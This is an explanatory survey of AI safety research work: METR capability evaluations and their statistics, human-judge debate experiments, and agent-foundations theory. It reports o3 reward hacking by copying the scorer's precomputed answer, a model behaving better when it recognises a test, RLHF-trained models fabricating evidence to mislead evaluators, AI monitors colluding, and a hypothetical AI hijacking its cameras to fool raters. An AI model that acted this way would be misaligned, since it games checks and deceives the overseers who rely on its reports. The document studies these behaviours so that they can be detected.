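Automatic scoring is easy to run and consistent, but it covers only what somebody thought to check. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted real changes to large open-source projects. Its code passed the tests that human developers had written for the same changes 38% of the time. METR staff then reviewed the work as a project's maintainers would, and judged none of it ready to merge. The code often worked but was untidy or lacked documentation or adequate tests of its own. The test results alone would have made the agent look much more useful than it was.

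Scores can also be wrong in ways that only a transcript shows. A transcript is the full record of a run, including the model's messages, its commands and their output. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR described a run in which OpenAI's o3 had to write a faster program. Instead, o3 searched the computer's memory for the answer the scoring code had already worked out, and returned that. The automatic scorer recorded a correct and extremely fast solution.

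METR looks for such cases with language models, keyword searches and manual reading, and several people review the suspicious runs before changing a score. Readers also check whether the model ran out of its text budget or was given a broken task. This work requires close reading of many pages and enough programming knowledge to tell a clever solution from a cheat. Borderline cases also require a rule, preferably written before anyone knows which model it would benefit.

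False failures on easy tasks can raise a model's measured time horizon. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes into successes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The occasional failures on very easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, so it crossed 50% at a longer task length. Without them, the curve was steeper and crossed 50% earlier. An evaluator who didn't understand how the curve is fitted would probably mistake this drop for a bug, since more successes should seemingly mean a better score.

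### Error bars

Suppose a model solves 30 out of 50 tasks, or 60%. If the tasks are an independent random sample of the kind of task the evaluator cares about, the standard error is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 50) ≈ 0.069,

or about seven percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, so it runs from roughly 46% to 74%.

Comparing two models takes far more data. If one scores 60% and the other 65% on separate sets of n tasks, the standard error of the gap is √((0.24 + 0.2275) / n). The five-point gap equals 1.96 standard errors when n is about 720 for each model. Even then, the experiment will detect a true five-point gap only about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes nearly 1,500 tasks per model, and many published comparisons use far fewer.

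Related tasks increase the uncertainty further. Suppose the 50 tasks are ten families of five, and a model that solves one task in a family tends to solve the others. With a correlation of 0.5 within families, the variance is 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3 times as large. The 50 tasks then contain about as much information as 17 independent ones, and the standard error grows from seven points to 12. Running each task again doesn't solve this, because repeats show how consistent a model is on these tasks but not how it would do on others.

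Comparing two models task by task gives a more precise estimate of the gap between them, because the difficulty of the tasks affects both alike and most of its effect cancels. Suppose two models attempt the same 200 tasks. Both solve 110, both fail 60, the first alone solves 10 and the second alone solves 20, so their scores are again 60% and 65%. Only the 30 tasks on which they differ help to separate them, and the standard error of the gap is about 2.7 percentage points. It would be about 4.8 points if the evaluator ignored the pairing and treated the scores as coming from separate sets of tasks.

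METR's suite had about 230 tasks in about 80 families in March 2026. METR weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so that a family of 16 counts as much as four unrelated tasks. It computes the confidence interval with a bootstrap, redrawing families at random, then tasks within them, then attempts, and refitting the curve each time. These choices require a good grasp of statistics, and mistakes are easy to make. For some time, METR's code contained an extra penalty on steep curves, which made recent models' curves too shallow and inflated their horizons. Removing the penalty lowered those horizons by up to 20%.

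That correction was small compared with the remaining uncertainty. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's 12-hour estimate. The interval is wide because the model solved so much of the suite that few tasks were left to show its limit.

The trend in time horizons is more reliable than any single estimate. ErnestScribbler found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation tried, while a consistent error in human times could move individual horizons by a factor of 2.3. If every human time is twice what it should be, for example, every horizon doubles but the growth rate stays the same. An error that grew with task length would distort the trend, as could happen if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest baseliners. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this without more data from METR.

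### The November 2026 results

By May 2026, METR was warning that its suite couldn't give reliable measurements above 16 hours. It responded with longer tasks and tasks that are hard to score automatically. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the results for public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that progress is still exponential on tasks with checkable answers. METR (2026) had found a doubling time of about seven months from 2019 to 2025, or slightly more than a threefold increase per year.

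Models are improving on tasks that require judgement but remain weaker there. Newsroom America reports that models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Models also designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, though the newest models reached "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Models can do much of the programming in an evaluator's job, but METR still needs people to decide what is worth measuring.

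Measurement is getting harder partly because of cost. Two human baselines for each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work, or $480,000 at $150 an hour, not counting pay for failed attempts. Long tasks are also less like the tidy ones METR started with. A week of real work involves colleagues, changing goals and knowledge of earlier decisions. Removing all that makes a task self-contained but less representative of the work. If the task writer leaves it in, people have to do the scoring, and they may disagree.

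Other tests also show a gap between tidy tasks and real work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that lead its own capability index. OpenAI reported that its models did worse on tasks its employees had assigned than on METR's original suite. These results are consistent with the growth in time horizons, which concerns checkable tasks, mostly in software, at a 50% success rate. But reports of a horizon have to state those conditions prominently, or people will take a 24-hour horizon to mean that a model can replace an employee for three working days.

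### When the model recognises the test

All these methods assume that a model behaves in the test as it would elsewhere. A model that recognises a test might hold back to appear less capable, which spoils measurements of ability, or behave unusually well, which spoils measurements of propensity, meaning what a model tends to do when it has a choice.

Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests AI systems for deception, ran into the second problem in a 2025 study with OpenAI, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. Training o3 to reason about a set of rules against deception cut its rate of covert misbehaviour from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also mentioned more often in its reasoning that it was probably being tested. Misbehaviour rose when the researchers removed such remarks from the reasoning and fell when they added them. So some of the improvement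 came from the model recognising the test, and 0.4% probably understates how often it would misbehave in real use.

Evaluators therefore have to make scenarios realistic, with plausible file names and emails that pose no obvious moral dilemma. They also read the model's reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, and compare runs with and without those signs. In its *Progress Report* (2025), METR describes how it used an AI system to review GPT-5's reasoning and concluded that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. METR also had OpenAI answer a checklist of questions to learn whether anything about the model might make the results misleading. Reading the reasoning works only while models write down what influences them. Researchers with access to a model's activations can instead steer it away from recognising a test, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5. This relies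 on the interpretability methods described in the previous section.

### Who does this work

In its 2026 job advertisements, METR divides the work among several people. For the role of *Member of Technical Staff, Research*, it wants someone who reliably notices "important but subtle methodological limitations", can make progress on a confusing question and writes excellent papers. A narrowly focused researcher need not do much software engineering. The person in this role should be the one to notice that the scale is flat between two and 30 minutes.

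METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* requires strong engineering, speed, and enough attention to detail to spot bugs in transcripts. Research taste, project management and strong writing are only bonuses, though the job includes presenting results and dealing with AI companies and regulators. Someone in this role has to get a new model running within days and notice when a score looks wrong.

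Applicants for METR's *Task Development Engineer*, a remote contract position, need several years of experience with complex software, a record of building hard evaluations, and an eye for ambiguous or badly specified tasks. An older METR advertisement suggested that designing coursework or work tests for people might also be relevant experience, which makes sense because a good task is much like a good exam question. For infrastructure, METR (2026) wanted an engineer with at least eight years of professional cloud experience to keep many thousands of test environments running at once, while familiarity with AI safety was a plus but not required.

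The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, covers a broader range of risks than METR. It tests whether models can help with biological or chemical weapons and cyberattacks, as well as testing for loss of control, so it needs specialists in those fields as well as engineers. It also builds Inspect, free software for running evaluations, which METR uses. Judging by the job-board figures in the first section, about a third of the institute's postings listed software engineering as a main requirement, roughly three times the share in the rest of the public sector.

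Apollo Research has a narrower focus. In advertisements for evaluation researchers, it has asked for Python, empirical research experience and skill at steering language models through prompts, scaffolds and fine-tuning, and has welcomed self-taught applicants. Human baselines matter less there, because testing whether a model deceives doesn't require knowing how long a person would take to do the same. An Apollo researcher has to invent a situation in which the model would benefit from deceiving someone, make it believable to the model, and then work out from the transcript whether the model deceived anyone or just made a mistake.

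## What does it take to run oversight experiments with people?

METR pays people to attempt its tasks to find out how hard the tasks are. In oversight research, the subject is people's judgement. A developer who trains a model on human verdicts needs to know how often those verdicts are right, what makes them wrong, and whether some procedure would improve them. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) argued that machine-learning training doesn't prepare anyone to answer such questions. Their main example was debate.

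### How debate works

The first section described debate as a test in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a judge. To use debate for training, the developer also rewards the winner at the loser's expense, so the systems learn much as a program learns Go by playing against itself.

Suppose two systems are debating where the judge should go on holiday, and one says Alaska while the other says Bali. The first objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. If the first has no good answer, Bali wins. The judge hasn't considered the cost or the jet lag, but a skilled opponent would have raised either one if it could have won the argument. So a short debate can replace a much longer investigation, as long as both debaters are good at choosing their strongest points.

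The scheme depends on the hypothesis that the most convincing argument leads to a true and useful answer. Irving and Askell suspected that this holds only for judges above some threshold of ability. Judges who can follow an argument and give up a mistaken belief would reach better answers than they could alone, but judges who accept anything that confirms a prejudice would train the AI systems to exploit it. Finding out whether most people are above the threshold requires studying people.

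No language model could hold a serious debate in 2019, so Irving and Askell proposed that humans take the AI systems' place, with one debater assigned to lie. Such an experiment involves no machine learning, but it needs a carefully chosen task. The experimenter has to know the right answer while the judge doesn't. The wrong answer has to be plausible, the judge needs some facts to check, and the judge should be able to identify the liar only from the arguments.

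Informal trials of debate show how easily these experiments can go wrong. In one game, two debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog and argued about which it was in front of a judge, who saw only a single pixel from each of them at the end. The honest debater usually won. But a judge could ruin the game by giving each debater 15 seconds to name as many details as possible, because people are bad at inventing details quickly and an AI system might not be. In another trial, on theoretical computer science, the judge misunderstood the question and believed the liar, and the honest debater didn't notice the misunderstanding in order to correct it. In the next debate, the judge could ask questions throughout, and every judge who read the transcript chose correctly.

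Others in the field later cautioned against reading the article's title too broadly. The work was open to people from many disciplines, including economics and political science, but it required a solid background in experiments. The few available jobs suited someone with roughly a PhD in quantitative cognitive science who had run studies with many participants, could program, and could work alongside machine-learning researchers. An economist who had never written code or run an experiment would not have been a strong candidate.

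### Why the early experiments disagree

The first sizeable experiments found no benefit from debate. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) used questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words, each with a correct answer and a tempting wrong one. Hired writers argued for each answer and picked supporting quotations. Then 194 online workers had 90 seconds per question to search the story and choose an answer. The quotations made them more accurate, but the arguments didn't help further.

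Debaters who write separate arguments can't answer each other, so Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added rebuttals in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* and allowed up to five minutes per judgement. The 16 judges were correct 72.2% of the time with arguments and rebuttals and 74.8% of the time with just the story and quotations, a difference that was not statistically significant.

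In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used the same collection of questions but didn't let the judges read the story. The debaters, mostly members of New York University's debate team, had the full text and could show the judge short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates. In a comparison condition called consultancy, a single adviser argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time, and judges were right in 74% of 96 sessions. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and advisers, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancy sessions, partly because GPT-4 was bad at arguing for wrong answers.

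In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) improved language models' arguments by generating 16 versions of each and keeping the one another model rated most persuasive. Human judges reached 88% accuracy with debate, 78% with a single adviser and 60% with no help.

The most likely reason for the disagreement is that Parrish and colleagues' judges could look for the answer in the story themselves, while the judges in the later studies depended on what the debaters told them. Michael and colleagues suggest two other reasons, that their judges could ask questions and could prolong the debate. Khan and colleagues' results count against both, because judges who only read a finished three-round debate did as well as those who took part in one. But none of these teams varied access to the story while keeping everything else the same,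 so the explanation based on access is still an inference.

The teams also compared debate with different baselines. Parrish and colleagues tested whether arguments were better than no arguments. The later teams tested whether debate was better than an adviser who was wrong half the time, which Michael and colleagues describe as a worst case of training on human feedback. A real assistant might be right nine times out of ten, and a judge who always believed it would then score 90%, more than judges scored with debate in either study. *Confirmation bias* studies this harder problem of helping people who already have an answer from a mostly reliable system. In one of its two studies, two groups could check GPT-4's answers online, but only one group got GPT-4's advice on how to check them. Because both groups could search, the comparison isolates the effect of the advice.

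### Judges with opinions, and models trained to please them

Few people have strong opinions about an obscure science-fiction story, so Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) used factual claims about COVID-19 in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics as judges. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while a single adviser lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. For mainstream judges, final accuracy was about 15 points higher with debate than with the adviser. For sceptics, whose beliefs most needed correcting, the gap was under five points and not significant.

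In the 2026 study from the first section, Carro and colleagues gave nobody a hidden document, and each participant judged only one debate. Accuracy rose significantly with debate and didn't rise with an adviser, but that doesn't establish a significant difference between the two groups. The published percentages imply that one group had about 90 judges and the other about 80. Their final accuracies differ by nine percentage points, which would often happen by chance with groups of that size. Because the groups started at different accuracies, comparing how much each one changed would be more informative.

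The study also tested several ways of combining judges' answers. Weighting votes by confidence gave the highest accuracy, 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy (63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after).

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied what happens without any such procedure. They trained one language model to answer questions about stories and another to write programs, using rewards meant to resemble human approval. They then asked people to judge outputs from before and after training. Approval went up, but correctness barely changed. People accepted 41.0% of wrong answers to the story questions before the model was trained and 65.1% afterwards. For incorrect programs, the acceptance rate rose by 18.3 percentage points.

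Nobody had told the models to deceive anyone, but the story model learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence, and the programming model learned to write code that passed people's tests while failing harder ones. The programming result is less surprising than it sounds, because Wen and colleagues had found that people testing programs wrote two or three simple tests each, and then rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. It's still useful to know that the code fooled real evaluators.

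Time pressure probably contributed too. Evaluators had three minutes for a passage of about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,750 words. Reading all of it would have required about 1,250 words a minute, several times a normal reading speed. The experiment therefore applies best to hurried evaluators, such as people a company might pay to rate outputs quickly.

### Recruiting judges and controlling what they know

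These experiments require many decisions that never come up when the only participant is a language model, such as whom to recruit. Michael and colleagues' 19 participants were mostly experienced debaters, and six were members of the research team. Khan and colleagues began with 30 judges and kept 21, based on their agreement with other judges and the quality of their written explanations. They avoided using the correct answers to select judges, since a developer wouldn't have those answers in the situations debate is meant for. Rahman and colleagues screened 650 people and selected 68 of them.

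Selecting judges this way is legitimate if the aim is to find out whether good judges can supervise an AI system. Irving and Askell expected developers to choose and train their judges, and hoped to find "superjudges" like the amateurs who consistently outperform experts at forecasting. But the results are then weak evidence about people in general, and a company that later used ordinary raters couldn't count on the same accuracy.

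Pay affects how participants behave. Parrish and colleagues paid online workers $0.15 per question plus $0.40 for a correct answer, to discourage guessing. Somebody who was right 65% of the time and took 90 seconds per question earned $16.40 an hour. Paying for stated confidence is harder. For each program, Wen and colleagues paid:

| Stated confidence | If correct | If wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $9 | $1 |
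| 75% | $4 | $2 |
| 50% | $2 | $2 |

If an evaluator is 60% sure, claiming complete certainty earns 0.6 × $9 + 0.4 × $1 = $5.80 on average, while claiming 75% earns $3.20 and claiming 50% earns $2. Claiming certainty pays best even for a pure guess. Wen and colleagues chose these payments to stop people from choosing 50%, and they warn readers not to treat the answers as real probabilities. The rise in confident mistakes is still informative, because the same payments applied before and after training.

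Michael and colleagues used a scoring rule that rewards judges for reporting their true confidence. A judge's score was log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the probability given to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge prolonged the debate. Before the penalty for extra rounds, a judge who believes an answer is 80% likely and reports 80% expects a score of 0.8 × log₂(0.8) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2) ≈ −0.72. Reporting 99% instead lowers the expected score to about −1.34, because the rule heavily penalizes confident mistakes. The score determined only a judge's place on a leaderboard and did not affect hourly pay.

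The experimenter also has to control what judges can see. Lying tends to take longer than telling the truth, so Michael and colleagues' software withheld the debaters' statements until both were ready. No participant judged two questions about the same story, because the first debate would have given away part of the plot. Wen and colleagues didn't tell evaluators whether an output came from before or after training. Khan and colleagues gave a single adviser twice as many words as each debater, so that debate wouldn't win just because the judge had more to read.

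Experiments in which judges interact with debaters need special software, which takes substantial engineering to build. Michael and colleagues needed nearly a year to get from their first pilots to final results, which they attribute to the design, engineering and logistics. Carro and colleagues showed each person one finished debate, so they could use a standard survey tool. Researchers who can't build an interface can still do useful work with a design that doesn't need one.

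University research with participants normally requires each person's informed consent and approval from an ethics committee, which Carro and colleagues obtained from the University of Buenos Aires. Oversight experiments raise a particular problem because they deliberately show people persuasive falsehoods. A falsehood about a fictional spaceship matters little, but one about COVID-19 could affect somebody's health. A careful researcher plans how to tell participants what was true.

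### How many judgements are enough?

Researchers can use a power calculation to find out how many judgements they need before they pay for any. Suppose debate really gives 84% accuracy and a single adviser 74%, as Michael and colleagues found. The number of independent judgements needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.84 × 0.16 + 0.74 × 0.26] / (0.84 − 0.74)² ≈ 256

The 1.96 is the usual threshold for significance at the 5% level. The 0.84 (unrelated to the 84% accuracy) is the extra margin that lets 80% of such experiments cross that threshold. The bracketed term measures how much individual judgements vary. The denominator is the square of the gap, so halving the gap would roughly quadruple the required sample size.

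But judgements from the same person aren't independent, since some people are better judges than others. If each judge gives 20 judgements with a correlation of 0.05, the number of judgements needed grows by a factor of 1 + (20 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.95, as it does with related test questions, to about 500 per group from 25 judges. With only five judgements each, about 310 would be enough, but the researcher would have to recruit and train 62 judges per group. If everyone judges under both conditions, differences in general ability largely cancel and the experiment can be smaller, but people may learn something under one condition that helps them under the other.

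With 154 and 96 judgements, Michael and colleagues had slightly less than an even chance of detecting a true ten-point gap, even if every judgement had been independent. An experiment of that size reaches significance only if the observed gap is about ten points or more, so if the true gap were five points, any significant result would overstate it at least twofold. Khan and colleagues found the same ten-point gap with 953 judgements, which is reassuring.

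After collecting the data, the researcher needs a statistical model that accounts for repeated judges. A simplified version of the one Michael and colleagues used is

p = σ(b + cx + u)

Here p is the chance of a correct judgement, x is 0 for debate and 1 for a single adviser, and σ is the same squeezing function as before. Each judge has their own value of u, which is positive for good judges and negative for poor ones. The fitted values were b = 1.8 and c = −0.7, so a typical judge (u = 0) would be right about 86% of the time with debate and 75% with an adviser. The correction raised the p-value from 0.04 to 0.0487, just below the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

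Researchers can also fool themselves by choosing the analysis after seeing the data. With five independent comparisons and no real effects, the chance of at least one "significant" result at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Carro and colleagues used Holm's correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on, and caps each result at 1, which is why some of their p-values are exactly 1.0.

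Preregistration protects against a wider range of temptations. The researcher publishes the hypothesis, sample size, exclusion rules and analysis before collecting data, so readers can spot later changes. Planning this far ahead is difficult in a young field, where the first version of a procedure rarely works. Michael and colleagues added the single-adviser condition four months into data collection, so the two conditions involved somewhat different people with different amounts of practice. Khan and colleagues handled this better by running seven smaller experiments to settle the prompts and word limits, then using new questions for the main test. A researcher can explore freely in the first stage and preregister the second.

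### What people report about themselves

METR's 2025 trial of software developers, though not an oversight experiment, shows why researchers shouldn't rely on participants' own impressions. Sixteen experienced developers supplied 246 real tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI tools. The developers expected AI to shorten the work by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had shortened it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

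When oversight researchers ask judges what helped, they risk mistaking ease for accuracy. In a survey of 16 of Khan and colleagues' judges, 75% said debates were easier to judge than single advisers. Judges were also more accurate with debates, but another procedure could feel easier because it makes people wrongly confident.

When METR began a larger follow-up later in 2025, AI tools had improved, and many developers no longer wanted to work without them, even on half their tasks. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they were holding back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to accept the restriction. The raw data suggested that AI now saved returning developers about 18% of their time and new recruits about 4%, both with wide margins of error. METR thought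 the true savings were probably larger, and in February 2026 it announced that it would change the study's design.

Suppose AI halves the time for ten tasks and makes no difference to ten others of the same length, so the true saving is 25%. If developers withhold five of the tasks where AI helps most, the average saving on the remaining 15 is only about 17%. Randomly assigning those 15 to be done with or without AI can't correct the error, because the missing tasks were never in the experiment.

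Oversight studies can go wrong in the same way, for example if judges may skip debates they find confusing, because the remaining debates will make the procedure look better than it is. Screening judges before assigning them to a condition keeps the comparison between conditions fair, although it limits whom the results apply to. If people drop out because of their condition, the comparison becomes unreliable. An experimenter has to record who left and when, and needs enough experience to suspect a problem when more people leave one condition than another.

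### When models replace the judges

Human judges are slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly use language models instead. Carro and colleagues analysed more than 75,000 decisions from models, roughly 150 times as many as from people. Some experiments have no human judges. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) sets models of different strengths against each other in debate and three other games. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that debate did best of the four games in that study at a given gap in strength, but that success fell in all of them as the overseen model grew stronger. The 2026 paper itself tests debate as a way to produce training rewards, using a judge that sees a problem, a proposed answer and a critic's argument.

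If a developer plans to use a model as the judge during training, testing that model is the right experiment, and leaving people out loses little. Using a model to stand in for a human judge is much riskier. Rahman and colleagues gave AI judges personas that imitated people with different backgrounds and beliefs about COVID-19. After a debate, these judges were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the real people. The AI judges might be better supervisors, but they didn't imitate the people accurately.

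Carro and colleagues found a larger discrepancy between human and model judges. For human judges, debate corrected far more wrong beliefs than it introduced. When the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4, acting as judge, to hold a mistaken belief about the topic, its accuracy fell from 13.1% before the debate to 8.1% after it. The prompt asked the model both to stay in character and to change its mind if the arguments were good enough, so it may have been following the first instruction. With no assigned belief, the model's accuracy started at 85%, probably because its training data included many of the facts, and debate had little room to improve it.

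People and models also differ in what persuades them. Khan and colleagues tested two weaker debaters that AI judges had rated very differently for persuasiveness, and human judges did about equally well with both. So a team that tunes a debate procedure on AI judges may not be improving it for human judges. Copies of a model also share its weaknesses. In Carro and colleagues' panels of identical models, judges in the minority tended to adopt the majority's answer whether or not it was right, and panels of seven were no more accurate than panels of three.

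Using models as judges shifts the work from recruitment and ethics review to writing prompts, budgeting compute and checking for memorised answers. The statistics hardly change, because 1,000 verdicts from one model on 100 debates are not 1,000 independent judgements. As a compromise for training, Michael and colleagues propose fitting an AI judge to human verdicts, then collecting new human verdicts as the debaters improve and the topics change. This still requires someone who can run human experiments, because the debaters will learn to exploit the AI judge's mistakes.

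## What does theoretical work such as agent foundations demand?

Theorists often can't test their ideas the way an oversight researcher can test a procedure on a hundred people, because the systems in question don't exist yet or nobody has settled what the question means. Besides definitions, theorems and counterexamples, theoretical work produces impossibility results, which are proofs that no method can have every property people want from it. According to 80,000 Hours, theoretical work offers fewer jobs than experimental work, especially for people who don't lead their own research.

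The central skill is turning a vague worry into a precise statement without losing what mattered. Petillo points out in *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy* that everyone can discuss loose questions about what it means for an AI to have "goals", but such questions are intractable. A precise measure, however, can leave out what mattered. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, gives the example of a content recommender meant to benefit its users. If the designers measure time spent on the platform instead of defining "benefit", content that makes people angry or addicted scores well.

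### Two programs that read each other's code

A theorist asking whether AI systems that can inspect each other will cooperate might start with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Defecting earns a player one more point whatever the other does, so standard game theory predicts that both will defect.

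In another version of the game, the players are programs that read each other's source code before choosing. The theorist wants a program that cooperates with copies of itself and can't be exploited, meaning it never cooperates with a program that defects against it. CliqueBot, which cooperates only if the other program's code is identical to its own, meets both requirements. But two CliqueBots defect against each other if one has an extra space in its code. The requirements were precise but left out the important condition that the choice should depend on what the other program does, not on the exact text of its code.

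*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a better candidate called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove, from the standard axioms of arithmetic, that the other program will cooperate with it. Arithmetic is enough because logicians can encode programs and proofs as numbers. When two FairBots meet, each one's choice depends on a proof about the other's, and both mutual cooperation and mutual defection look consistent. Löb's theorem, which also underlies the five-and-ten problem in the first section, determines which outcome occurs.

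By Löb's theorem, arithmetic can prove □P → P, where □P means "P is provable", only when it can already prove P. This is surprising, because it seems obvious that whatever arithmetic proves is true. The proof assumes that arithmetic proves □P → P and uses a self-referential sentence L, which is equivalent to □L → P ("if L is provable, then P").

1. Suppose L is provable. Then □L → P is provable too, because it is equivalent to L.
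2. If L is provable, arithmetic can also prove that it is, simply by checking the proof. So □L is provable, and combining it with □L → P gives a proof of P.
3. Arithmetic can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves □L → □P. With the assumption □P → P, it therefore proves □L → P.
4. But □L → P is equivalent to L, so arithmetic has now proved L. That makes □L provable, and P follows from step 3.

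For the two FairBots, let A be "the first program cooperates" and B be "the second program cooperates". Their code guarantees that

A ↔ □B and B ↔ □A.

1. Suppose "A and B" is provable. Then A is provable and B is provable.
2. Since B is provable, the first program cooperates. Since A is provable, the second one does too. So "A and B" is true.
3. Arithmetic can follow steps 1 and 2, so it proves □(A and B) → (A and B).
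4. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic proves "A and B". Each program finds a proof that the other cooperates, and both cooperate.

The argument uses only half of each equivalence, that a program cooperates if it finds a proof. The other half, that it cooperates only if it finds one, protects it from exploitation, as long as arithmetic proves only true statements. FairBots written in different programming languages also cooperate with each other.

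Intuition is unreliable here. A more generous program cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect, yet two of these programs defect against each other. The proof uses the same two equivalences and the same four steps, with A and B now standing for "the first program defects" and "the second program defects". *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) argues that game theory is badly equipped for such cases, since even the outcome of a single game can be hard to foresee.

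### Modelling, logic and philosophical judgement

The proof is short, but several choices came before it. One modelling choice was to let the programs search for proofs of any length, which no real program can do. Barasz and colleagues call their switch from programs to logical formulas a "bait-and-switch", and justify it by saying that versions with a limit on proof length behave the same way if the limit is high enough. Critch and colleagues use the generous program to show that the limit matters. With a limit of ten characters, it finds no proof that an unconditional defector will defect, so it cooperates and loses. With a limit of a billion characters, it finds the proof and defects.

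Extending the argument to limited searches required new logic. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016; journal publication 2019), Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of bounded length. In July 2026 an AI system found a gap in the published proof, and Critch corrected the theorem's hypothesis. Levine lists the related question of how high the limit must be before two FairBots cooperate as still open.

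Deciding whether FairBot is a good agent requires philosophical judgement. It cooperates with a program that cooperates unconditionally, earning 2 points when it could have had 3. Barasz and colleagues consider this a serious flaw, though no theorem establishes that a good agent should take advantage of a harmless one. They therefore designed PrudentBot, which also demands a proof that its opponent would defect against an unconditional defector. An unconditional cooperator fails that test, so PrudentBot defects against it.

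Theorists also need judgement to decide whether cooperation is desirable, since the mathematics is the same whether they are trying to bring it about or prevent it. When two AI systems debate, or one monitors another, cooperation between them could mean collusion against the people in charge. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) treats mutual cooperation as the danger for this reason.

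### Skills in three research programmes

FairBot either finds a proof or doesn't, but people often have to judge how likely a mathematical claim is before anyone has proved it. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) tried to define good judgement of this kind. Ordinary probability theory can't define it, because it requires B to be at least as probable as A whenever A implies B. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is a 7, so anyone following this rule would have to be as sure of the digit as of the sum.

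It wasn't clear what would count as a solution, so the team collected 17 properties that philosophers, logicians and computer scientists had wanted from one. Some of them conflict. For example, no computable method can have beliefs that are consistent in the long run and also become certain of every universal law as it checks more cases. The team designed its method around two properties, computability and resistance to exploitation. The method treats each probability as the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true. It must set prices so that no trader with an efficient strategy and a limited appetite for risk can make unlimited profits. Ten of the other properties follow from this. As a result, the method learns to give about a 10% chance to a distant digit of π being a 7, if nobody has an efficient way to predict that digit.

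This work required wide reading in philosophy as well as logic, and finding one condition that implied many others. The team worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has since changed strategy. The paper is better evidence of the skills involved than any job advertisement.

Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda relies more on established mathematics. It uses tools from theoretical computer science to study what a learning agent can achieve and under what conditions. One of its open problems concerns "traps", which are irreversible changes in an agent's situation. An agent that learns by trial and error can't safely discover a trap by falling into it. The agenda turns the worry that an AI system might do permanent damage while learning into a mathematical question about what an agent can learn when some mistakes can't be undone. Another problem, "antitraining", is how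 to stop a system from learning one subject while it learns others.

Kosoy's 2022 advertisement, *Hiring a mathematician to work on the learning-theoretic AI alignment agenda*, required a record of proving "non-trivial original theorems". The typical candidate would have a doctorate in mathematics, theoretical computer science or theoretical physics, but the degree was not required. Kosoy, who directs AI research at the charity that placed the advertisement, is a PhD student. Useful backgrounds included learning theory, complexity theory and functional analysis. The recruit would choose and solve problems with little or no guidance, and the charity would judge the results by their estimated effect on AI risk, not by academic publication metrics. Someone with a bachelor's degree in mathematics who asked about applying was told that the post needed people who could already contribute at a very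 high level.

The Alignment Research Center has used a more adversarial method. Christiano (2021), in *My research methodology*, describes alternating between proposing a way to train a safe AI system and thinking of a plausible story in which it goes badly wrong. One proposal was an AI system that predicts what its cameras would record under each plan and picks the plan whose video people rate highest. In the failure story, the system understands the world better than the raters and finds a plan that secretly takes over the cameras and shows the raters a fiction that looks better than any real future. Christiano didn't know whether or when this would happen, but one plausible story was enough to reject the proposal and look for another.

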